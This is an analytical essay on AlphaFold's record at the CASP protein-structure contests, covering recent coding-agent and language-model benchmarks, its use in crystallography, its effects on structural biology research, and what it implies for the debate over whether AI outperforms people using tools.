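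Mao and Yang took their account from the supercomputing centre, which has an interest in the result. They give ranks but no scores, and they don't compare the team with AlphaFold 3. At CASP15 the winner's median on single proteins was only 3.8 GDT_TS points above a standard AlphaFold run, so a team can finish first by a small margin. Mao and Yang identify only the protein–nucleic acid result as a server ranking and don't say whether people intervened in the others. The first place on antibody complexes matters most, since antibodies were AlphaFold's best-known weakness, but without scores there is no way to tell how many of these complexes the team got right.

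DeepMind had meanwhile moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects, according to The Decoder's 2026 summary of Financial Times reporting, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

### Coding agents with the older tools

Coding agents, which are general-purpose language models that write and run their own programs, emerged as a new kind of competitor in late 2026. *Dream-Folding-Bench*, a preprint by Tong Zheng and colleagues dated 3 December 2026, tested 12 of them, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the CASP16 targets. The agents had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom and could not use AlphaFold or any other neural network. They could search databases of sequences and structures in the open-book version of the test, but not in the closed-book version.

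The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases, which suggests that it often got the overall path of the chain right. Without them it averaged 24.1, no better than a random model.

The agents' results with databases also differed greatly between kinds of target. They came near AlphaFold 3 when a close template existed, but their average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's when a search found no template. Expert teams before 2018 had the same strengths and weaknesses.

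Experimenters have published CASP16 structures since the contest, so an agent with an up-to-date archive could look up the answer. The abstract doesn't give a cut-off date for the databases, but the scores make a serious leak unlikely. If the targets' structures had been in the archive, a template search would have found a match for every target, but it found none for some. There is also no sign in the closed-book scores that the models had memorised the published coordinates during training.

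Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use physics to check their own work. For targets that an agent had attempted twice, they looked at whether Rosetta's energy function or a traditional force field would pick the attempt with the better true score. Both picked correctly barely more often than chance.

This looks inconsistent with Roney and Ovchinnikov's finding that Rosetta's energies had a correlation of 0.760 with the true quality of a protein's candidate structures, but they had thousands of candidates per protein. Sorting a large, varied set is easier than choosing between two attempts by the same agent, which may share the same mistakes. Energy functions are also very sensitive to detail. A nearly correct model with two atoms slightly too close together can score worse than a tidy model with the wrong fold. The CASP11 pipelines lost the Foldit players' best models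 of T0822 in a similar way.

According to the preprint, people have underestimated coding agents. An average of 56.9 is impressive for a general-purpose program with a time limit, but it doesn't show what the older tools can do at their best. In 2014 Baker's server spent years of processor time on each difficult sequence, using software that specialists had improved for 17 years. No human experts took the test, so it can't show whether a person with the same tools and time would have done better. On proteins without templates, a capable agent could not make up for the missing neural network, even with access to the databases. This supports the view that AlphaFold's advantage on these proteins comes from what its network learned in training.

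### Language models without tools

Other tests from the same weeks measured how well language models could predict protein structure without programs or databases. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) gave them the sequences of recently released proteins and asked for their secondary structure and contacts. On 12 proteins that the paper classes as unmatched, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon labelled 76, 73 and 69 per cent of residues correctly as helix, strand or loop. Giving every residue the best single label would have scored 57 per cent, and a fourth model scored only 54 per cent.

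The accuracy of the predicted contacts varied much more. Fable 5.2 got 18 of 19 contacts right for a kinase, which belongs to a very large and well-studied family of enzymes. It got none right for two other proteins, although its secondary structure predictions for them were about as good. The model may have recognised the kinase family and recalled its typical shape, or it may have worked out the structure from the sequence. The experiment did not test which.

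OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* similarly reports that the company's models match or beat specialised programs on most protein tasks but are still clearly weak at predicting complete structures. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says some scientists suspect that part of the models' success comes from reproducing training data.

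### Agents that can use a structure predictor

Agents may be more useful for running specialised programs than for replacing them. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an agent that works with an existing structure predictor and doesn't change the network. For each pair of proteins in a complex, it does the following:

1. It runs the predictor and reads its confidence scores.
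2. It writes and runs its own analyses of the alignment.
3. It changes how many sequences the alignment contains and how it pairs the two proteins' relatives.
4. It keeps a record of what helped and tries again.

The agent never sees the true structure. On three test sets, it raised the average accuracy of the predictions and made it easier to pick a good model by its confidence score. The best model in each batch improved less than the average. This suggests that the predictor could often produce a good structure already, and that the agent's changes made good structures more common and easier to recognise.

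The leading expert teams at CASP15 used AlphaFold-Multimer in the same way, adjusting alignments and choosing among models. The agent's results come from benchmarks whose answers already exist, so they are weaker evidence than results from a blind contest. The results also depend on the predictor's own confidence scores, which can be wrong, as they sometimes were for AFsample at CASP15.

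## Structural biologists after AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 also affected the crystallographers and electron microscopists who determine the structures that CASP uses as its answers. Solving one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). CASP's organisers said AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy, but it had not replaced this work by early 2024. Biologists were still depositing about as many experimental structures as before, and some were using AlphaFold's predictions to solve them.

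### Predictions against the X-ray data

When AlphaFold 2 disagrees with a published model, the prediction may be better, as with the NMR target T1029 at CASP14. A published crystal structure is the experimenter's interpretation of an electron density map, which shows where the electrons in the crystal are. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions and published models with these maps to check which were right.

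They started with 215 crystal structures from a six-month period in 2021 and 2022, all solved with a method that crystallographers mostly need for difficult proteins. They recalculated the maps from the original X-ray data, using AlphaFold's predictions instead of the published models, so any bias in the maps should have favoured the predictions. They then kept the 102 structures whose rebuilt models fitted the data best. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Many predictions were slightly bent or had domains at the wrong angle, but correcting for this by computer raised their correlation only to 0.67.

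The next table shows how far the predicted alpha carbons were from the published ones, by AlphaFold's own confidence score (pLDDT).

| Confidence | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row comes from 926 pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing the same protein packed differently in crystals. Proteins flex, so even two good experiments differ a little. The typical error in AlphaFold's most confident predictions was about twice that difference, and one residue in ten was far enough off to mislead someone relying on its exact position.

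Among residues with a confidence of at least 70, 20 per cent of the side chains differed clearly from the published ones, and 7 per cent both differed and conflicted with the map. For the pairs of crystal forms, these figures were 6 and 2 per cent. The papers describing the 102 structures named 733 residues as important in some way, and AlphaFold had the side chain clearly wrong for 53 of them, the same 7 per cent.

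The sample probably makes AlphaFold look more accurate than it is. It leaves out 113 structures for which the automatic rebuilding worked less well, possibly in part because the predictions were poor. In the sample, 86 per cent of residues had a confidence above 90, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins. However, the team used the single-chain version of AlphaFold 2, which is at a disadvantage on proteins that take their shape next to a partner.

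Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the details by experiment, especially where a protein binds something AlphaFold 2 cannot model. They are crystallographers, and one of them, Randy Read, had already argued for continued experiments in an editorial, *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (Read, Baker and colleagues, 2023), but they published their data, so others can check the figures. The study does not cover AlphaFold 3, which may do better on some of these details.

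### Molecular replacement

An X-ray detector records how strong each diffracted beam is but not its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. A crystallographer needs both to calculate the density map. One solution is to run further experiments, often on crystals that contain heavier atoms. The other, which is usually quicker, is to borrow the phases from a model of a similar protein. This is called molecular replacement:

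1. Take a similar structure and remove or play down the parts that are probably wrong.
2. Rotate and shift it by computer until the diffraction it would produce best fits the measurements.
3. Calculate the phases from the placed model and combine them with the measured strengths to make a first map.
4. Rebuild the model to fit the map, calculate a better map from it, and repeat.

In step 2, programs score each position by its log-likelihood gain:

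LLG = ln P(data | placed model) − ln P(data | same atoms at random)

A value above 60 usually means that the position is right. A predictor's error estimates are useful in step 1, and AlphaFold 2 estimates its own errors fairly well. If Δ is the estimated error of an atom in ångströms, the program spreads the atom's density by B = 8π²Δ²/3. An atom with an error of 1 ångström gets a B of about 26, and one with an error of 2 gets about 105, so doubtful atoms have much less influence on the result.

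*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, an earlier paper by Terwilliger's team, reports that the method works best if about half of the model is within 1 to 2 ångströms of the true structure. Crystallographers usually look for a solved relative that shares at least 30 per cent of the target's residues. Before AlphaFold 2, a protein without such a relative often needed the extra experiments.

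### Trials with the CASP14 models

In earlier rounds of CASP, assessors measured how useful models were for molecular replacement only on targets with templates, because almost no free-modelling predictions were good enough to be worth testing. Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, scored models for all 96 evaluation units from 2020. AlphaFold 2's average z-score was 8.28 on the molecular replacement score, compared with 2.65 on GDT_TS. The molecular replacement score drops steeply as errors grow, so AlphaFold 2's accuracy gave it a larger lead on that measure.

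That score is a calculation, but the assessors of high-accuracy models also tried using predicted models to solve crystal structures. Millán and colleagues report that this worked for 30 of 32 structures. The models needed no trimming for 26 of these and automatic trimming for three. For the remaining one, the assessors had to split the model into domains by hand.

A second team, using only AlphaFold 2's models, solved 31 of 34 structures and two more in part, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. The team could not solve T1048, a single long helix that CASP had dropped as a target, with these models, but solved it with a generic helix. The two partly solved structures were a large viral polymerase and a bundle of helices whose exact angles are hard to predict. Li, Fan and Ding (2024), in *Solving protein structures by combining structure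 prediction, molecular replacement and direct-methods-aided model completion*, later solved both by placing AlphaFold 2's predicted domains separately and improving the map step by step.

CASP14's refinement contest gives some idea of how useful the other groups' models were. The assessors tried molecular replacement with the starting models for 13 targets. All three starting models from AlphaFold 2 worked, but only two of the 13 from other groups did. In nine of the 13 cases where the starting model had failed, at least one refinement group improved it enough to work. Four targets count twice in these trials because groups also got extra time on them. The Baker and Feig laboratories did best. Conventional tools could therefore often produce a usable model with expert work, whereas AlphaFold 2's models usually worked without refinement.

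The assessors ran these trials after the structures were known, but T1058 was still unsolved. Its experimenters had already tried related structures and models from CASP's servers without success. They solved the structure by combining AlphaFold 2's models with phase information from their own experiment.

Later trials on larger sets gave similar results. The review *AlphaFold two years on* reports that molecular replacement with AlphaFold models succeeded for 208 of the 215 difficult structures that Terwilliger's team collected. An automatic procedure then produced what the review calls a high-quality model for 87 per cent. The later comparison with density maps used a stricter standard, which only 102 of the 215 met. In *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024) tried AlphaFold 2 and other approaches on a large set of structures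 that had originally needed phasing experiments, and only 3 per cent remained unsolved.

Cryo-electron microscopists work from images, so they don't have the phase problem, but they still have to fit a chain of atoms into a map. They can place a predicted model in the map and adjust it. Nobody has measured how often they do this as thoroughly as for crystallography, because it is harder to trace from the deposits.

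### The number of experimental structures

Hill and Stein's paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, examines what biologists did after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 and its first 365,000 predictions in July 2021. Biologists' choices depend on funding, habit and careers as well as accuracy, so the study can't show whether AlphaFold predicts better than an expert team.

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 protein structures that experimenters deposited in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to March 2024, excluding near-duplicates and proteins of the COVID-19 virus. The number per quarter did not fall after AlphaFold's release and may have risen slightly. Papers reporting such structures also appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* about as often as before. By the end of the period, over 60 per cent of new deposits used data collected after the release, so experimenters were not just finishing old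 projects.

Hill and Stein plot these counts without a comparison group, an estimated effect or a margin of error. The counts rule out a collapse in experimental work, but not a moderate effect in either direction, because deposits might have grown faster or slower without AlphaFold.

Hill and Stein also checked whether experimenters had moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence for the proteins they solved fell by one point, a small change given a standard deviation of more than ten. But an average can hide changes within a field, and Hill and Stein cite a 2026 working paper by Jerry Qian, who found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists did turn away from those AlphaFold predicted with a confidence above 90.

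Experimenters may have carried on because they want to keep using skills that took years to learn, or because they need information that a prediction doesn't give. They can determine a protein's structure while it is bound to a particular drug or partner, whereas AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one default shape. Leading journals still publish this work, which Hill and Stein take as evidence that habit isn't the only reason, though the reviewers may have the same habits.

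About three quarters of the structures in the sample came from X-ray crystallography. After the release, crystallographers solved a larger share of their structures by molecular replacement. For proteins with no detectable similarity to an earlier structure, the share of projects using the method rose by 21 percentage points from just under half. For proteins that shared up to a third of their residues with an earlier structure, it rose by 12 points from just over 70 per cent. For the rest, it rose by five to seven points from about 90 per cent.

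Projects on proteins without a relative above the 30 per cent threshold had been about 40 percentage points less likely to use molecular replacement, but by 2024 the gap was below ten. It began to close only after AlphaFold's release, which is good evidence that AlphaFold was the cause. By 2024, among molecular replacement projects that named a starting model, over half of those without such a relative used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

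This change affects a minority of projects, because 87 per cent of all the structures in the sample already had a close enough relative. Hill and Stein didn't measure how much time the predictions saved. If they saved a lot, it is a little surprising that the number of structures stayed level. Crystallographers may have spent the time on harder proteins, or slower steps such as growing crystals may limit how many structures they can solve.

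### The proteins biologists study

AlphaFold had a clearer effect on biologists who use structures but don't determine them. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had studied for years how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown, helped the team guess that it and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises the egg. The team then confirmed this by experiment.

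To find out how common such shifts were, Hill and Stein used the papers that the curators of SwissProt, a database of well-documented proteins, had linked to 546,646 proteins. They excluded papers on structure determination. Only 8 per cent of the proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021, so a prediction added much more information about the other 92 per cent. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed, with a model that in simplified form is

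ln(expected papers) = α + λU + τP + κUP

U is 1 for a protein that had no structure before the release, and P is 1 from 2022 on. The model compares percentage changes because the proteins with structures started with about nine times as many papers each. The effect of interest is the extra growth for proteins without a structure, e^κ − 1, so a κ of 0.150 means 16 per cent.

| Outcome | Extra growth for proteins without a structure | 95% interval |
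|---|---|---|
| All papers | 16% | 14% to 19% |
| Papers, split among the proteins they cover | 22% | 19% to 26% |
| Papers on a single protein | 25% | 21% to 30% |
| Drug-binding measurements | 2% | −22% to +34% |

The intervals are based on the paper's standard errors. The effect on papers grew to between 35 and 40 per cent by 2024. The effect is smaller, at between 7 and 17 per cent, if a protein also counts as solved when a relative with 30 per cent similarity has been solved.

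These are relative changes. The same model shows the number of recorded papers per protein falling after 2021 in both groups, by about 39 per cent for proteins with a structure and 29 per cent for those without. Much of the fall is probably due to the time SwissProt's curators take to add new papers. The study is therefore evidence of a shift in attention and doesn't show that biologists published more overall. Part of the effect could also arise if the curators added papers on little-known proteins sooner than papers on other proteins.

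Hill and Stein counted citations to check whether AlphaFold was behind the shift. By 2024, papers on proteins without an earlier structure cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 per cent more often than papers on other proteins did. But only about 2 per cent of papers overall cited them, so either most users of the predictions didn't cite AlphaFold or something else contributed to the shift. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in the preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also used the 2021 release as a natural experiment and found that it redirected researchers' attention.

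The last row of the table covers an early step in drug discovery, measuring whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no shift towards the proteins without an earlier structure, but the interval is so wide that an effect as large as the one on papers is possible. Drug companies also leave many of these measurements unpublished. Hill's own explanation, in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), is that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up. Before a company looks for a drug, for instance, biologists have to show that the protein plays a part in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals.

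## What the case shows about AI and people with tools

AlphaFold's record at CASP bears on a wider dispute about whether AI can outperform people who have good tools, including AI tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it rarely can. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but stayed under people's control. The essay doesn't mention AlphaFold or protein structure, so anyone who tests its claims on CASP has to interpret them first.

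### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of the word "intelligent" in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". They think people are special because they use tools and can make other intelligences part of their own. As AI improves, people can do more with it.

The other is their prediction that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which people's limitations are "so telling that AI is able to blow past human performance", as it does in chess. They explain chess by speed, because a chess program calculates so much faster than a person that a human partner can hardly do better than play its moves. Few jobs need such speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole.

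In many other areas, they think people already come close to the best possible result, because chance causes some "irreducible error". An election forecaster, for instance, can't allow for a scandal that hasn't happened yet. They give two examples, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially teams with simple automated tools. Their human baseline therefore includes people who use tools.

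Neither claim rules out a narrow program that beats everyone at one task. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they disagree that capable systems will inevitably gain dangerous amounts of power, by which they mean the ability to change the world around them. AlphaFold 2 fits this part of their view well. It is extremely good at one task but has no power of its own, because it only predicts the structures people ask for.

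### AlphaFold as "superhuman" AI

Researchers at DeepMind have called AlphaFold superhuman. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) sorts AI systems by how wide a range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. It rates performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of those adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

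*Levels of AGI* (2023), a DeepMind paper, puts AlphaFold in the superhuman level for narrow systems because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence "above the level of the world's top scientists". The chess program Stockfish is in the same level, and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one level lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another DeepMind paper, adopts the same classification.

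The paper's reason for calling AlphaFold superhuman doesn't specify what tools the top scientists have. In 2020 they had Rosetta, I-TASSER and their own neural networks, and AlphaFold 2 outperformed all of them. By 2022 they had AlphaFold 2, and the best teams did a little better than the program alone. Compared with scientists who use AlphaFold 2, the program does not beat 100 per cent of people, so it isn't superhuman by the paper's definition.

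Morris and colleagues leave open whether people being compared with an AI should be allowed to use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. A buyer would learn little from comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. By the same reasoning, the realistic alternative to AlphaFold since 2021 has been a biologist who uses it.

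*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar, counting a general system as superintelligent if it is "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". CASP14 came close to this comparison for a single task, since AlphaFold 2 beat a composite of the best model from any of 145 other groups. Those groups were competing, though, and might have done better as one organisation.

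### Three comparisons

People arguing about whether AI outperforms humans may be comparing it with people who have no tools, people with older tools, or people who can use the same AI. CASP has never compared AI with unaided people, because nobody enters without software. The Foldit players came closest to competing unaided, but they relied on Rosetta's energy function and never competed against AlphaFold.

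Popular accounts often make that comparison anyway. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has described AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Blekhman quotes this in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* among several bold claims by AI leaders that he disputes. Five years of a doctoral student's time for each of the 200 million proteins in AlphaFold's database does come to about a billion years. But the calculation compares a prediction with years of laboratory work. In 2020 a biologist could already get a prediction from an automatic server within days, and it often had the right fold if the protein had a close relative of known structure.

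CASP did measure the other two comparisons:

| Comparison | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI against people with earlier tools | CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold 1 was well ahead on proteins without templates and had no clear lead on the rest |
| | CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 was far ahead on almost every protein |
| AI against people with the same AI | CASP15 (2022) | Leading teams were slightly ahead of a standard AlphaFold run on single proteins and further ahead on complexes |
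| | CASP16 (2024) | Expert teams were level with automatic servers on single proteins, and the best were ahead of AlphaFold 3 on complexes and RNA |
| | CASP17 (2026) | Xinhua reported ranks but no comparison with AlphaFold 3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about intelligence concerns people who have the same AI, so CASP15 and CASP16 test it, at least for this task, while AlphaFold's famous wins don't.

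Their prediction about tasks is harder to match to a row. In chess, their main example, the program beats an unaided player, beats a player with an older program, and gains almost nothing from a human partner. Single-protein prediction was close to that point by 2024, when one laboratory's human and automatic entries scored almost the same. Expert help still improved results on complexes and RNA.

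### The argument that AlphaFold refutes the claim

Some critics of the essay use protein structure prediction as a counterexample, on the grounds that human slowness had nothing to do with the result. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. The groups that lost at CASP14 were experts with the best tools of their time.
2. The winner was an AI system, not simply a better team of experts.
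3. The margin was large and real.
4. AI keeps its lead when the experts can use AlphaFold themselves.
5. Structure prediction is typical of scientific work.

The first three premises show at most that AI beat people with earlier tools. To refute the claim about intelligence, the critic must also show that AI keeps its lead once experts have AlphaFold. To refute the prediction that such tasks are few, the critic must show that structure prediction is typical, since the prediction could still be true with one more exception besides chess.

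### The losers' tools

The evidence for the first premise is strong, since the losers in 2020 included the makers of Rosetta and I-TASSER.

A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that good tools existed but no single team had all of them, a complaint AlQuraishi made about the 2018 contest. On this view, CASP14 measured how badly the field was organised as well as how good its tools were.

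The composite of 145 groups is a partial test of this. It used the best model every time, which no real collaboration could have done, and AlphaFold 2 was still far ahead. Better cooperation in choosing models could not have closed the gap. A team that merged the rivals' methods into one program might have done better than any of the models they submitted, but nobody built such a program, so this is a guess.

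By 2020 the best rival models for difficult proteins averaged 66.5 on GDT_TS, and the field had been improving quickly since 2014. GDT_TS measures how closely a model matches the real structure, not the percentage of correct answers. Critics sometimes say that people had plateaued at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold reached 90. This weakens their own case, because AlphaFold 2's win is more impressive if its rivals were improving.

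### Whether the winner was AI or a team

DeepMind's staff entered AlphaFold 2 in the contest, checked its predictions and sometimes intervened. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably describe this as people using AI to compete against people with worse AI.

The skill at predicting structures is in the software. DeepMind's manual work added little in 2020, and at CASP15 the standard AlphaFold run, without an expert team, came close to the winner on most single proteins.

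The losing teams' programs also did most of the work without human help, however. CASP14 was largely a contest between new software and old software, with experts behind both. A defender of the essay can say that this happens whenever a better machine replaces an older one, and that nobody concludes from a faster loom that looms have overtaken weavers who use them.

The critic's best reply is that AlphaFold 2, unlike a loom, may hold knowledge that its designers lacked. Baker's and Zhang's groups wrote much of what they knew about proteins into their programs, whereas DeepMind's engineers built some geometry into AlphaFold 2 and let training supply the rest. Roney and Ovchinnikov's experiments suggest that the network learned something like an energy function, and a better one than Rosetta's. If so, its makers could not have written down what it learned, and they can't easily read it out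 of the network now.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a general version of this point, the "bitter lesson" in AI research that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They accept this as an observation about methods but say it has never been close to true of finished products, which still need a great deal of hand-written engineering. AlphaFold 2 supports both claims. Its training mattered more than any hand-made rule about proteins, yet it is a specialised design that took a large team years to build. The general-purpose coding agents that tried CASP16 targets in late 2026 without such a system did far worse on proteins without templates.

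The answer therefore depends on what "winner" means. AI made the predictions, but a team of experts built the AI. The first fact is the one that matters for whether AI can do a task better than people with earlier tools, while the second matters more for whether AI will do science without people.

### The margin and the limits of human performance

Blind testing and several independent measures make the 2020 margin one of the best-established results in this field. The 2018 margin depended on the type of protein. Fortune (2021) reported that AlphaFold "handily beat all the other teams" that year, which is right for proteins without templates but misleading for the others, where AlphaFold 1 had little or no lead.

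Large margins are also evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's two explanations of when AI wins. Speed is a poor explanation here, because Rosetta already calculated far faster than any person and used much more processor time than AlphaFold 2 on a difficult protein.

Someone defending their view could count fast learning as a kind of speed. AlphaFold 2 trained on a large part of the known protein structures in about 11 days, more than anyone could study in a lifetime. People in many fields have this limitation. If it counts as a telling one, AI may be able to blow past people on more tasks than the chess example suggests.

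The experts' predictions were also far from the limit set by irreducible error, so there was room to beat them. In 2020, the error in their best backbone predictions was typically several times the difference between two crystal structures of the same protein. Researchers only had to compare their models with experimental structures to see this gap, even before AlphaFold closed most of it.

They have no such measure for geopolitical forecasts, because nobody can run an election twice to see how much of the result was chance. This is one of the main points on which critics attack the essay. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress, agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the best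 possible forecasters. The political scientist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them and software that combined their estimates later improved on that.

CASP has a similar history. Every round from 2014 to 2020 produced a best result that would have looked out of reach one or two contests earlier. AlphaFold therefore supports the AI Futures Project on the narrow point that good human performance, even with good tools, is weak evidence of where the limit is. It doesn't show that forecasting has as much room for improvement as protein structure prediction had, and the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is one of the more plausible cases of a field near its limit.

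### What happens when experts get AlphaFold

The claim about intelligence is nearly true by construction. A team with access to AlphaFold can submit its prediction unchanged and get the same score. The team can do better or worse only on the targets where it overrides the program, and its average advantage is

advantage = r × [p × g − (1 − p) × l]

A team's average advantage over AlphaFold is r × (p × g − (1 − p) × l), where r is the share of targets on which the team overrides the program, p is the share of those overrides that turn out well, g is the average gain when they do and l is the average loss when they don't. If a team overrides AlphaFold on 10 targets out of 100, gains 20 GDT_TS points on six of them and loses 30 on the other four, its advantage is 0.1 × (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30), which is zero even though most of its overrides improved the prediction.

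People with AI can therefore always match AI if they know when to leave its output unchanged, but CASP shows that this is hard to know. Groups at CASP15 and CASP16 often failed to recognise the best of their own models. On single RNA molecules in 2024, only 12 of the 65 groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server, although anyone could have used it for free. Some groups below it may have preferred to test their own methods, and some may not have attempted every target. Still, access to a tool doesn't guarantee results as good as the tool's.

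The best expert teams beat AlphaFold, so the fourth premise is false in its simple form. AlphaFold's lead disappeared as soon as the experts could run it. The essay's defender can add that experts helped most where AlphaFold was weakest. The clearest example is Kozakov and Vajda's success with antibodies at CASP16.

Some of this advantage may have come from automation rather than from people. Wallner's mass sampling followed fixed rules, and the Yang laboratory's server did as well on single proteins as its human entry. Both are programs that use AlphaFold as a component and do much of what expert users do.

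This weakens the reason behind the claim more than the claim itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat tool use as what makes human intelligence special. If programs can also use tools, the relevant contest is between people using AlphaFold and other software using AlphaFold. In 2022 and 2024 people were still ahead on complexes, and on RNA the best human groups led the best servers by a small and shrinking margin. In 2026 a research agent adjusted alignments and reran a predictor much as expert teams do, though only on benchmarks whose answers already existed. The experts' remaining advantage may therefore be temporary, but no agent has yet eliminated it in a blind contest.

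The AI Futures Project mocks the idea of counting a person and a machine as one unit. Its reply cites a partly humorous 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. One of the paper's jokes is that a person standing on top of a train is larger than either one alone. The comparison fits single proteins, where AlphaFold now accounts for nearly all the accuracy. It fits antibody complexes less well, because the best human experts added a great deal there.

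### Whether structure prediction is typical of science

*How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) calls AlphaFold 2 AI's biggest success in science so far and a prototype for how AI may affect discovery more widely. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, told Fortune (2025) that AlphaFold had proved AI could contribute to science and benefit humanity. Both statements are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. As a prototype, AlphaFold could be the first of many similar systems or the only one that works, depending on what made it possible.

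Protein structure had four features that suited machine learning especially well:

1. **The question never changes.** A sequence goes in and a set of coordinates comes out, for every protein. DeepMind could write one training score and apply it to all of them.
2. **A large public archive holds the answers.** Experimenters had deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank for decades. At $100,000 each, the roughly 210,000 structures it held in early 2024 would cost about $21 billion to produce again.
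3. **A computer can score an answer at once.** DeepMind's developers could try a design, measure it on old CASP targets and drop it if it failed, without waiting for an experiment or a referee.
4. **A blind test shows which gains are real.** Every two years, CASP gave the field new proteins whose answers nobody could have used in training or tuning.

The value of CASP's blind test is easy to underrate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests had in effect given it part of the answer. CASP entrants can't be given a target's structure this way, because nobody has published it yet.

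Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* (2025) reports that, even before generative AI, errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. It also cites a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. Contests like CASP would have caught many of these errors early.

RNA prediction lacks only one of the features. It has the same kind of question, similar automatic scores and the same blind contest, but its archive is far smaller. AlphaFold 3 did not dominate there, and accuracy was low for everyone. This suggests that AlphaFold's success in 2020 depended heavily on the protein archive, though the comparison is imperfect because AlphaFold 3 also failed to search for RNA templates.

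Antibody complexes suggest that the list is incomplete. The archive is larger for them, but the sequence alignment can't show which parts touch. For proteins, AlphaFold had a second source of evidence in the hundreds of millions of known sequences, and few other subjects have anything like it.

### Problems with and without these features

Weather forecasting has all four features. The question is the same every day, weather agencies hold decades of records, a computer can compare a forecast with what happened, and tomorrow's weather provides a blind test. Machine learning systems now rival the physics-based models that agencies spent decades improving. Forecasts also have an irreducible error, since small uncertainties grow until a detailed forecast becomes useless after about two weeks. AI can improve forecasts only up to that limit.

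In mathematics, automatic checking can take the place of an archive of past results. If a theorem is written in a formal language, a program can check every step of a proposed proof, so an AI system can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, learned in this way by playing itself, since the rules determined who had won. AlphaFold couldn't do the same, because only an experiment can show whether a predicted structure is right. In subjects where rules can determine whether an attempt succeeded, AI needs less help from earlier researchers than it did with proteins.

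Other problems, including some closely related to protein structure prediction, lack most of these features. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* points out that AI tools can't simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside a cell. Researchers have no large archive of protein motion on which to train such tools.

It is even harder for a machine to learn from examples how to show that a protein plays a part in a disease. Finding the answer can take years of experiments in cells and animals, no program can score it immediately, and researchers may disagree about what the results mean. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold redirected some biologists' attention but had no clear effect on early drug research, where steps like this one determine how fast the work goes.

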